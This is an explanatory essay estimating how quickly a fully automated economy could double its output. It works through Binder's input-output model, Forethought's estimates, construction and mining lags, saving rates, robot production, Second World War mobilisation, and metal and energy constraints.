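| 6 months | 0.70 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

With a two-year lag, making machines ten times as productive, from *a* = 10 to *a* = 100, raises the growth rate from 1.1 to 2.0. Shortening the lag to ten months while keeping *a* at 10 would have the same effect. Doubling *a* again from 100 to 200 raises the growth rate by only 14%, because once the lag is long compared with the payback time, growth depends roughly on the logarithm of *a*.

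This weakens Feynman's case for small machines. If new shops of either size had a one-year lag, perhaps because they had to wait for a power connection, the full-size shops would double every 41 weeks and the small ones every 20, cutting the small shops' advantage from fivefold to about twofold.

Lags reduce growth less in Binder's model because its economy grows more slowly to begin with, at a rate closer to the first column than the last. With round-the-clock shifts and robot costs but no lags, it grows at 0.79 per year. A one-year lag on buildings and other structures cuts this to 0.60, and a two-year lag cuts it to 0.49. Lags on equipment matter about as much, since structures make up only about half of the capital. A six-month lag on equipment alone cuts the rate to 0.64.

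The 0.59 in Binder's summary is based on lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Materials wait on average for only about half the construction time, as in Feynman's workshop, because the last ones go in just before the building opens. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to about a year of construction, which is reasonable for a factory built by robots working day and night, though optimistic for a nuclear power station. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and permits can add to that. Some specialised equipment takes more than a year to arrive.

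### Methods suited to cheap labour

Everything so far assumes that robots would use the production methods of 2017. Firms chose those methods because workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought elaborate, durable machines that saved labour. In Binder's model, robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage, while capital becomes scarce because it is so profitable to reinvest. Firms would then want more labour and less capital, which lowers B in the equation and raises g. Binder's central estimate, which allows for this shift, is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

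The safest part of the increase comes from dropping what only people need, such as offices, shops, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This brings the rate to 0.88 if builders also match the fastest construction times on record and never wait for permission. Binder gets a modest further gain by assuming AI would run average plants more like the best ones.

Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could raise the rate further. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would wear out when the economy was a billion times larger than when it was built. Its last 20 years of work would be worth almost nothing compared with the machines its builders could have made sooner by using less steel. Together with a shift from specialised machinery towards robot labour, these changes bring the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

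The free-labour growth rate in American tables has more than halved since 1947, as industry replaced workers with machines. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers but used less capital per tonne of steel, so it may be the better mill if robots do the work. Binder found 97 industries whose products are comparable across the decades, and used a computer to choose the best method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Allowing old methods only for the most comparable goods, and leaving out what only people need, gives 1.12. Allowing them for all 97 industries, and adding better management and less durable equipment, gives 1.69 to 1.84.

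The lower end of the range is much better supported than the upper end. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made an engineering guess at how flimsy each type of equipment could become, with no measurements to support it. Some of the comparisons between decades use price indices instead of tonnes or kilowatt-hours. The estimated effect of cheap labour comes from studies of small changes in wages, which may be a poor guide to a fall of more than 90%.

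### Forethought's year, and what learning could do

Forethought reaches a similar figure by simpler methods. One of them compares the value that American manufacturers add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 the value added was about half the value of this capital, so manufacturing would need about two years to reproduce it. Forethought expects better management by AI to make this two to four times faster, and estimates about a year or less. The calculation covers only manufacturing, but power stations, roads and mines have to grow too, and Binder's tables include them.

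The other method is to calculate how quickly a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. Binder's estimate of six weeks is shorter mostly because he assumes a cheaper robot.

Forethought considers a doubling time of five months too short, for a reason that fits the input-output results. The price of a robot normally includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because that cost is spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double in a year, the number of factories has to double too. The price of that year's robots must then cover a whole new set of factories, which makes the factory cost per robot ten times as large. Rushed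 construction also costs extra. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and removing the cost of human planning and design brings it back to about one. Elsewhere in the same note, though, Forethought puts the first doublings at "a few years", so the estimate is quite loose.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a self-financed doubling time measured in months as a soft lower bound on speed, because investors attracted by high returns would fund new robots faster than the robots' own earnings could. Outside money can make one industry grow faster than the economy around it. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times, by drawing steel, glass and workers away from other uses. But once robots and their suppliers make up most of the economy, they can no longer draw on a larger one, and the von Neumann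 rate applies again.

Forethought's more important argument is that the growth rate would rise above one doubling a year. Industries' costs usually fall as they produce more. In the studies Forethought collects, most industries had to double their production between one and ten times to halve their costs, and the economy as a whole had to double its production three times. Forethought argues that if machines become half as costly to make, they can multiply twice as fast. It expects this to take between one and five doublings.

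If output at first doubles in a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of output, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. Output would be 512 times as large after five and a quarter years. If the growth rate instead doubled after every five doublings of output, output would be 32 times as large after five years. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

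But halving costs doubles the growth rate only if it applies to everything the economy has to copy. If some type of capital improves more slowly and nothing can replace it, it could hold back the rest, which Forethought mentions as a major uncertainty. In the two-industry example, making workshops ten times faster raised the growth rate by 11%. Lags also limit the gain. With a fixed six-month lag, making machines eight times as productive, from *a* = 1 to *a* = 8, raises the growth rate from 0.70 to 2.4, a factor of 3.4. Learning would therefore have to shorten construction as well as make machines cheaper. It would probably shorten construction somewhat, but concrete needs time to set and an advanced chip now spends about 90 days in production.

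### How far can we trust these numbers?

The input-output data are from 2017, the latest year with detailed tables. Their age is a minor problem, because if the maximum growth rate has kept falling at its average pace since 1947, it would now be about a tenth lower than 0.61. The tables also predate the boom in data centres and contain no humanoid robots, so Binder had to model the robot industry as a mix of existing industries, with 40% machinery, 30% electronics and the rest cars and electrical equipment. Errors in this mix matter less than errors in construction or metals because robots are a small part of the total.

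Using dollars instead of physical quantities gives the same growth rate, as long as every buyer pays the same price for the same thing. In the two-industry example, suppose that a unit of electricity costs $2 instead of $1. Each machine then needs twice as many dollars' worth of electricity, but each generator also produces twice as many dollars' worth, so the growth rate doesn't change.

A single line of the table can cover very different products, which is a problem because the calculation treats them as interchangeable. A dollar of "electronics" could be a doorbell or an advanced processor. Binder notes that coarser tables gave a lower growth rate for the United States, 0.54 instead of 0.61, and infers that finer ones would generally raise it. That isn't guaranteed, because a broad category can also hide a scarce product among plentiful ones.

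Chips are the likeliest example. One reader of the series argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be hard with current technology, and that chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder, under the username djbinder, replied that chip plants are a small share of the economy's capital, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long delays. By the lag formula, if chip plants have a two-year lag and the economy grows at 0.59 per year, builders have to start 3.3 times as many plants each year as they finish, which is affordable for a small industry.

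It may not be feasible, and Binder admits to not having studied chips in detail. The tables are also weak here because their capital data cover only about 70 broad industries. A chip plant therefore gets the average capital requirement for electronics manufacturing, although chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world. Another reader suggested that plants for older, less advanced chips would be much easier to multiply, which would help if robots could manage with such chips. Binder agrees that if AI needed a thousand times more computing than a brain, growth could be much slower, at least until computing became cheaper.

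If automation is full, none of this seems likely to turn a doubling time of about a year into one of decades. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), raised a different objection, accepting that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but thinking it revealed very little about how likely one is. The objection is fair, because a von Neumann growth rate is a maximum that assumes machines can do every job, owners reinvest everything, and industries are already in the right proportions. Today's economy is far from those proportions. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output, compared with 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

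## How long would today's economy take to change over?

An economy can't quickly raise machinery from 1.1% of its output to 17.1%, because it needs machines to make the extra machines, and shops, hospitals and houses are little use for making them. The economy can't grow at the von Neumann rate until it has built those machines.

If machines that can do every job went on sale tomorrow, investors would compete for machine tools and construction crews, so Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first. Underused factories would run longer hours, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted.

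### Starting from a seed

In the simplest model of the changeover, investors put a share s of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. Let Y be the GDP of the old economy, which stays constant, and K the capital of the automated sector, which can grow by itself at rate g. Then

growth of K per year = g × K + s × Y

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after t years is

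K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes capital worth k years of GDP to produce one year's GDP, this happens when K reaches kY. Solving for t gives

time to first doubling = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the result in years for k = 3, which is roughly the American figure.

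| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.3 per year | g = 0.6 per year | g = 1.2 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than four times as long. A seed half as large needs to double only one more time to catch up, so halving s adds at most one doubling time of the automated sector to the wait, or 14 months if g is 0.6. Halving g slows every doubling, which lengthens the waits in the table by roughly 50% to 80%.

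Binder treats 13% as a rough upper limit, because private investors now put that share of American GDP into buildings, equipment and housing. Even this is generous, since most of the money replaces things that have worn out, and the old economy would shrink if investors diverted all of it. If investors diverted 5% of GDP instead, and g were 0.6, the first doubling would take six years.

The model's bigger flaw is that it treats all of GDP as interchangeable. Investors with 13% of GDP to spend can't buy more machine tools than toolmakers can produce.

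### The changeover industry by industry

Binder has therefore also modelled the changeover with the 2017 input-output tables, condensed to 71 industries because the full tables made the calculation too slow. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's plant to use and what new plant to build. No industry can produce more than its plant allows. Foreign trade and consumption stay as they are today.

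The planner needs a goal, but the choice of goal makes little difference. Someone who wants as many shoes as possible in ten years should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey will similarly go out of the way to use a turnpike, or motorway.

In this model, machinery and metals double within months because the United States now makes little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, take the longest because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as the yardstick for the whole economy because everything else needs energy. The table gives the years from the start of full automation, including the cost of robots and computing but no lags.

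| How long plants run | Utilities reach 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Round-the-clock shifts | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The third doubling takes 1.5 years at current hours and 1.1 years with round-the-clock shifts. The changeover is almost complete by then, since doubling at the maximum growth rate would take 1.3 and 1.0 years, respectively.

Longer hours help so much partly because existing plants can produce more before anyone builds new ones. But there are hardly any robots at the start, so people would have to work many of the extra shifts in the first year or two.

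Lags and the share of output that people save also matter. The next table gives the years to the first doubling of utilities and the additional years to the second, assuming round-the-clock shifts.

| Most that people save | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% of output | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
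| 30% of output | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then over 3.3 |

A half-year lag delays the first doubling by more than a year and a half, because it applies at every step. Toolmakers have to expand before turbine makers can, and turbine makers before power companies can.

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years, with an average lag of three to six months. At today's usual construction times, the lag would be six months to a year. While people still do much of the building, four to six years therefore seems a better estimate for an economy that saves half its output.

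Using existing buildings and machines would not speed up the changeover much. The United States has about $50 trillion of them, but most are houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which people are using and which would make poor factories. When Binder let the planner demolish them and reuse the materials, the first doubling came at most a few months sooner.

The starting point could be better or worse than the one in the model. If companies take years to automate every job, they will already have built some of the machinery by the time they finish. But in the model, every job is automated from the first day, whereas Forethought expects physical work to be automated after office work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

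Forethought also argues that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers. This is hard to reconcile with Binder's results, in which utilities take almost five years to grow eightfold even with full automation, round-the-clock shifts and no lags. Human workers could exceed that rate only if AI showed them how to get several times as much output from each plant.

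### Would people save enough?

If consumption stayed at today's level while output grew, the saved share of output would pass 60% after two years and approach 90% after four. Binder accepts that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long, so the table includes cases with lower caps on saving. With no lag, utilities double in under six years even if people consume 80% of output. Saving more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because toolmakers and builders can't expand faster however much money they are offered.

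Consumption can't grow much at the start, because some industries already sell consumers everything they can spare. In another version of the model, consumption stays flat for a year and then grows steadily. At one of the higher growth rates Binder tried, this delays the first doubling from 2.4 to 3.2 years.

But would people save even half of what they produce? Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that technology determines how profitable investment can be, while human nature determines how much people are willing to invest. People are impatient, and those who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to go without today. The return that savers require is

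r = p + a × g

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and a is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Hanson takes to be about 1. Savers then require a return of 5% a year when consumption grows at 2%, but 63% when it grows at 60%.

Suppose that capital can produce new capital at rate A, as in the AK model, and that investors keep a fraction i of the return. The rest goes to others, for instance to competitors who copy an improvement. With a constant population, savers receive iA and the economy grows at sA, where s is now the saved share of all output. Putting these into the equation gives

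s = i/a − p/(aA)

When capital is very productive, the last term is small, so people save a share of roughly i/a. The table shows what this means if A is 0.6 per year.

| a | Fraction of the return investors keep | Share of output saved | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 95% | 1.2 years |
| 2 | all | 48% | 2.4 years |
| 3 | all | 32% | 3.6 years |
| 1 | half | 45% | 2.6 years |

Nobody knows which values would apply, and the results in the table depend heavily on them, so Binder doesn't use this kind of calculation to predict saving. Even in the slowest case, the economy doubles about every three and a half years, far faster than today's.

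Hanson doubted that any single technology would bring fast growth. In an ordinary economy, better technology mainly leads people to invest in more projects, while the return stays close to what savers require to put off spending. The return rises a lot only if even the worst funded project becomes very profitable, so the technology has to improve nearly every kind of capital. Computers had not done this by 1998, and Hanson thought it more likely that many technologies together would bring fast growth, perhaps around 2150.

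That date came from extending a rise in saving since the 18th century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the extrapolation rested on only three reasonably good data points, and that people might have saved more because their savings had become safer. Hanson didn't defend the extrapolation, and agreed that falling risk could partly explain the rise. The condition about the worst project is more useful than the date. Full automation comes much closer to meeting that condition than computers did, because almost every investment project needs labour.

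Hanson also argued that investors waste unusually high returns by racing to be first. If only the first firm to launch a product will profit, several firms will start too early and spend the expected gains trying to beat one another. Robot designers could easily waste money this way, but builders of steel mills are less likely to, because a tenth mill is still useful after competitors have built nine.

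Binder expects high saving for a different reason, which is that companies and countries would have to reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, an owner who reinvests 80% doubles their capital every 12.5 months, and after ten years has twelve times as much as an owner who started with the same amount and reinvested 50%. The first owner consumes less at first, but consumes more than the second in under four years.

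This argument is stronger for the long run than for the changeover. If the owners who reinvest 80% start with a tenth of all capital, they need almost nine years to own as much as everyone else. By then, utilities would have doubled at least twice in most of Binder's scenarios. Saving in the first few years would depend more on returns, taxes and subsidies.

### Could robot makers keep up?

In Binder's model with round-the-clock shifts, the number of robots rises from almost none to 20 million in about four years, and to hundreds of millions in eight. The industry is tiny today. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Tesla was still installing its first production lines for the Optimus humanoid in July 2026, and that Elon Musk told analysts there was "no existing supply chain" for it.

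In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing, so the trend is weak evidence of demand for useful robots. Denain and Rivière therefore consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, when factories might be making 200,000 humanoids a year.

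The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and each humanoid needs six, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year even if every reducer goes to them. Factories are the other constraint. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

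Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Human workers build all the robots in these estimates, so robots that build robots could eventually speed up production.

These are annual production rates, whereas Binder's 20 million is the total number of robots. To compare them, suppose production grows steadily from 200,000 a year and keeps growing at the same rate for a fourth year. The plausible range then gives 13 to 28 million robots after four years, which includes Binder's figure. The clearly achievable range gives only 4 to 8 million.

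Binder's assumed price of $30,000 per robot also looks reasonable at this scale. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) starts from a cost of about $100,000 per robot at 10,000 robots a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar power. Robots would then cost $30,000 each at about 420,000 a year, and roughly $10,000 at ten million.

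The agreement on robot numbers is encouraging, but robots are a small part of the model, and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover the power stations that take longest to expand.

### How fast did American industry change in the Second World War?

The war is a better test because a whole economy had to change what it made. Monthly munitions output rose from $500 million in 1940 to more than $5 billion by the summer of 1943, doubling about every 11 months. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, aircraft production rose from about 13,000 in 1940 to more than 96,000 in 1944.

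*War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, the agency that directed American war industry, shows how unevenly the economy grew.

| | 1941 | 1944 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber (tons) | 8,383 | 753,111 | 90-fold |
| Munitions ($ billion, 1943 prices) | 8.5 | 61.3 | 7-fold |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 807 | 2,179 | 2.7-fold |
| Steel (million tons) | 83 | 90 | +8% |
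| Total output ($ billion, 1939 prices) | 111 | 135 | +22% |
| Consumer spending ($ billion, 1939 prices) | 69.7 | 68.3 | −2% |
| Consumer durables, such as cars ($ billion, 1939 prices) | 6.0 | 2.3 | −62% |

This is the pattern in Binder's model, where small industries multiply quickly and large, capital-intensive ones grow more slowly. Consumption also stayed almost flat, as Binder assumes. Total output grew by only 22% in three years, but that is weak evidence against much faster growth under full automation, because industry was running out of workers. The armed forces added almost ten million people, and unemployment fell from five million to under one million.

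Factory space doesn't look like an insurmountable obstacle to making robots either. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet. American aircraft makers expanded their factories from 13 million square feet before the Second World War to more than 167 million in 1943, according to *McNair Paper 50*, a study of wartime mobilisation.

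The war also gives an idea of how much effort the changeover would take. War production rose from 9% of total output in 1941 to 40% in 1943. Raising investment from today's 18% of GDP to 50% would be a shift of about the same size. In wartime, the government could decide who got steel and stop factories from making cars. Americans' personal savings rose from $3 billion in 1939 to $37 billion in 1944, which the encyclopedia article *Economy, World War II* attributes partly to shortages of things to buy. Unless governments stepped in, investors in robots would have to achieve a similar shift through high profits.

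Even with its powers, the War Production Board couldn't keep industry in balance. Machine tools and factory buildings ran short first. Once the new tools were in place, they used metal faster than the mills could make it, and when there was enough metal, bearings, valves and small electric motors ran short. For the first 20 months after the United States entered the war, more items were behind schedule than on schedule. Binder's model assumes a planner who knows years in advance how many bearings every industry will need, so a real changeover would probably take longer than the model's figures for the same lags and saving.

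## Would raw materials or energy run short?

During the war, American factories ran short of metal because the mills couldn't keep up. An economy that keeps doubling could also run short of ore. There might be too little in the ground, the remaining deposits might cost too much to mine, or new mines might take too long to open. Energy could run short for the same reasons, with oil wells and power stations in place of mines.

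Slow mines would limit growth most in the first few years, while poorer deposits would make each doubling a little harder than the last. A fixed total supply of a material wouldn't matter until the economy came close to using it all, and then its use would have to stop growing.

### What happens as ore gets poorer?

An ore's *grade* is the share of its weight that is the wanted metal. The grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Ignoring losses, a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of ore at 0.5% and 400 tonnes at 0.25%. Halving the grade therefore doubles the rock to haul and grind, and roughly doubles the trucks and mills needed. The amount of smelting per tonne of copper does not rise, because mills turn both rich and poor ore into a concentrate of about 30% copper.

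*The AI industrial explosion* assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal doubles whenever the ore grade halves. This is a compromise between two measurements of energy use. Fizaine and Court found an increase of about 50% across 34 metals, but their figure includes smelting. Koppelaar and Koppelaar looked only at mining and milling and found a steeper increase, because poorer ore also needs finer grinding.

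The energy needed to extract scarce metals may jump once their ores run out. Skinner argued in 1976 that these metals, which include copper, nickel, zinc, silver and gold, occur in two very different forms. Copper ore contains separate grains of a copper mineral, which a mill can grind free and float off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common minerals, and getting them out means breaking down the rock chemically. Very little copper occurs between these two forms. Geologists call the gap the *mineralogical barrier*, and crossing it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. For copper, the barrier probably lies at a grade of about 0.1%. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier.

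### Copper in a tenfold economy

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the world's buildings and machines would therefore take roughly another 800 million tonnes. The table assumes copper use grows in the same proportion for larger economies, and uses Binder's estimates of how poor the ore would get.

| Size of the economy | Copper mined since the beginning (billion tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne |
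|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.6 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4.0 | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 8.0 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

A 3.3-fold increase looks manageable, but the second column shows a bigger problem. Copper reserves, meaning known ore worth mining at today's prices, come to 0.98 billion tonnes, enough for one doubling of the economy. All the copper that geologists think they could eventually find comes to five or six billion tonnes. A tenfold economy would need 7.2 billion more tonnes, so copper would run out when the economy was seven to eight and a half times its present size. Binder warns that the cost estimate is probably unreliable near tenfold growth. Tenfold growth isn't an extravagant goal, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

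A much larger economy has to use less copper per machine. The main substitute is aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as copper-wound ones. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 MWh of electricity per tonne, but because half a tonne replaces a tonne of copper, the total energy needed is about the same for both.

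Other scarce metals have less convenient substitutes. Dysprosium, which helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, always occurs with other rare-earth elements. Getting enough of it could mean processing 50 to 100 times its weight in elements that nobody wants, and mining capital per tonne would rise sevenfold if the economy grew tenfold. Motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only a tenth as much magnetic energy. The Pacific seabed holds more nickel than all the reserves on land. It lies in lumps four to six kilometres down that machines could vacuum up, though nobody has yet mined them commercially.

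### How much would dearer metals slow growth?

Binder reran the input-output model with more capital in the mining industries. For the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times. Together these increases lower the maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77 per year. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, the rate would still be 0.75.

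The effect is small because mining accounts for only about 1% of American output, and a fast-growing economy uses far more iron than copper. Binder also assumes that factories keep using the same materials, which overstates the cost. But the calculation treats scarcity only as an expense and doesn't cover cases where a metal is unavailable at any reasonable price, so it works well for the first two or three doublings but poorly for the fourth.

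Binder's tables put gold and silver in the same category as iron, but one reader calculated that extracting today's output of the two metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. People would use less as the price rose, as the reader acknowledged, though electronics need some gold. Jewellery and bank vaults hold far more gold than electronics makers use in a year. These stocks help less with silver, because industry uses up a larger share of it.

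Forethought guesses that resources won't be the bottleneck, because past shortages never capped GDP growth. People used materials more efficiently, switched to other ones or got better at mining. A reader replied that for most of history, a shortage of good land did keep people close to subsistence. The modern record is more relevant to metals, but modern economies grew by a few per cent a year, so miners and engineers had decades to respond. With a doubling every 14 months, they would have far less time.

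### Could mines open fast enough?

Copper mines have taken an average of 17.5 years to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026). For mines of all kinds, Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, found that 203 mines discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025 took an average of 14 years. That average is too low because it leaves out deposits discovered in those years whose mines hadn't opened by 2025. Another 29 mines that hadn't yet opened were on course to take nearly 30 years. The International Copper Association Australia's *The Long Road To Copper* describes a study of 268 mines that took an average of 24 years, ranging from about 10 in Laos to 34 in Zambia.

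Binder's model allows six months for buildings and other structures. If mines take longer to open, companies can make up for the delay, as with chip plants, by starting more mines than they finish. If the economy grows at rate g and a mine takes T years to open, they have to start e^(gT) mines for every one they finish.

| Years to open a mine | Mines started per mine finished, at 3% growth | At Binder's 0.59 per year |
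|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 19 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 365 |
| 17.5 | 1.7 | about 30,000 |

The time it now takes to open a mine is manageable at 3% growth but would be unworkable at 0.59 per year. Mining is a small enough industry that it could start three times as many projects as it finishes, but not hundreds of times as many. For metal supply to keep up with a yearly doubling, mines would have to open within about two or three years of being started.

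Much of the delay in opening mines today comes from exploration, studies and permits rather than digging. In the 268-mine study, discovery, exploration and technical studies typically took almost 12 years. Manalo finds that permits, which robots can't speed up by working faster, are the main reason for delays at mines due to start in 2026 or later.

Mining companies could at first skip searching for new deposits, because they already know of many unused ones. S&P Global counts 263 major copper discoveries since 1990, containing 1.4 billion tonnes, including copper already mined. Of these, 165 have never produced anything. However, only 17 are under construction or preparing to produce, and 135 still lack a finished feasibility study.

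Doubling the world's stock of copper in five years would take 160 million tonnes a year, seven times what mines produce now. Fast growth would probably need less, because the growing part of the economy would be factories and power lines rather than houses, and growth might begin in one country. But even a quarter of the 160 million tonnes would mean nearly tripling copper output if today's users kept buying as much as they do now.

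Expanding existing mines is quicker than opening new ones, and most of the latest growth in known copper came from deposits at existing mining sites. But *Acid test*, a mining.com article on the International Energy Agency's 2026 minerals outlook, reports that the capital cost of expansions has risen 65% since 2020, to levels once typical of new mines.

One critic of fast-growth forecasts asked who would finance these mines if AI pushed up interest rates. If investors could earn Binder's 0.59 a year elsewhere, a dollar invested in a mine for five years would have to return $19. Copper would have to become very expensive to justify that investment, and manufacturers would switch to aluminium long before then. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, is plentiful, and American aluminium output grew 2.7-fold in three years during the war. Delays in opening mines would therefore probably lengthen the changeover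 and affect which metals the new machines contain, but they seem less likely to prevent fast growth afterwards.

### Oil, gas and coal

Mined copper stays in use, but fuel is gone once people burn it. Binder therefore estimates how much oil went into building today's capital, for example in making cement and moving materials. The estimate is about a third of all the oil people have ever used, or 500 billion barrels.

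About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Making three more copies of today's capital would use all of it, so quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust oil. This is optimistic, because cars, ships and chemical plants would keep using oil in the meantime. Including that use, Binder estimates that one more copy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, in which case oil would run out when the economy was 2.5 to 3 times its present size.

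People could make liquid fuel from coal or gas, as some companies already do. Gas would last much longer than oil, since people have used only 16% of it. If the economy grew tenfold, that share would reach 88%, and each unit of gas would require three to four times as much capital. Coal could support many more doublings of the economy, though miners would have to dig deeper for it. Burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate, so climate damage limits coal use more tightly than supply does.

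The cost of oil and gas matters much more to growth than the cost of metals. If wells needed five times as much capital per barrel, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58.

### Running on electricity

An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would have to run almost entirely on electricity. Total electricity use would rise by only 42%, because an electric motor needs about a third of the energy that an engine does. Binder replaced all fossil fuels in the model with one power source at a time, using American government projections of what each will cost.

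| Power source | Growth rate at 2023 costs (per year) | Growth rate at 2030 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without batteries | 0.61 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 18 months |

A gas power station is fairly cheap to build, and its operator buys fuel as needed. Almost all the cost of a solar farm or nuclear plant comes at the start, so a growing economy has to invest much more capital in one before it produces any power.

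The figures for solar and wind without storage are too high, because they assume factories that run all night. The factories could run only by day, but they would then lose the round-the-clock shifts that raised the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.79. The figure for solar with batteries may also be too high. One reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. A real grid would need less storage because it would mix several sources, but it would also need transmission lines, which the calculation leaves out.

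These growth rates exclude lags. The lags that lower Binder's main estimate from 0.70 to 0.59 would lower the solar-and-battery figure from 0.45 to about 0.40, at which the economy doubles every 21 months. Lags would reduce growth more with nuclear power, because nuclear plants take longer to build. Giving up fossil fuels would reduce growth more than every metal shortage in the model, but the economy would still double in about two years.

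### How fast could a power system pay for itself in energy?

The *energy payback time* of a power system is the time it takes to generate as much energy as it took to build. If making a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) and the panel produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

In the input-output model, solar power built with present methods has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits its growth to 0.64 per year. If the modeled economy leaves out offices and other capital that only people need, switching from fossil fuels to these solar panels lowers its maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 per year.

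Today's solar panels take a long time to generate as much energy as was used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years outdoors, and most of their weight protects them. If the number of panels doubles every few months, most will be too new for this durability to matter. Binder, with help from Claude, has therefore sketched a system that would last only one year.

Its panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well enough to work at half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The panel weighs 100 grams per square metre, around a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary glass one. Sunny places receive an average of about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. With an efficiency of 25%, and a further loss of a fifth to dust, heat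 and wiring, the panel delivers

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

Making each square metre takes 4.1 MJ. At 40 watts, the panel returns this in about 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

A complete system that stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 km has a payback time of about 10 days, and the panel accounts for only a small part of this. Cables, converters and pylons account for more than six days, and would account for less over shorter distances. Batteries add about two days. They would store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. This wastes almost half of the electricity, but the main ingredient costs very little.

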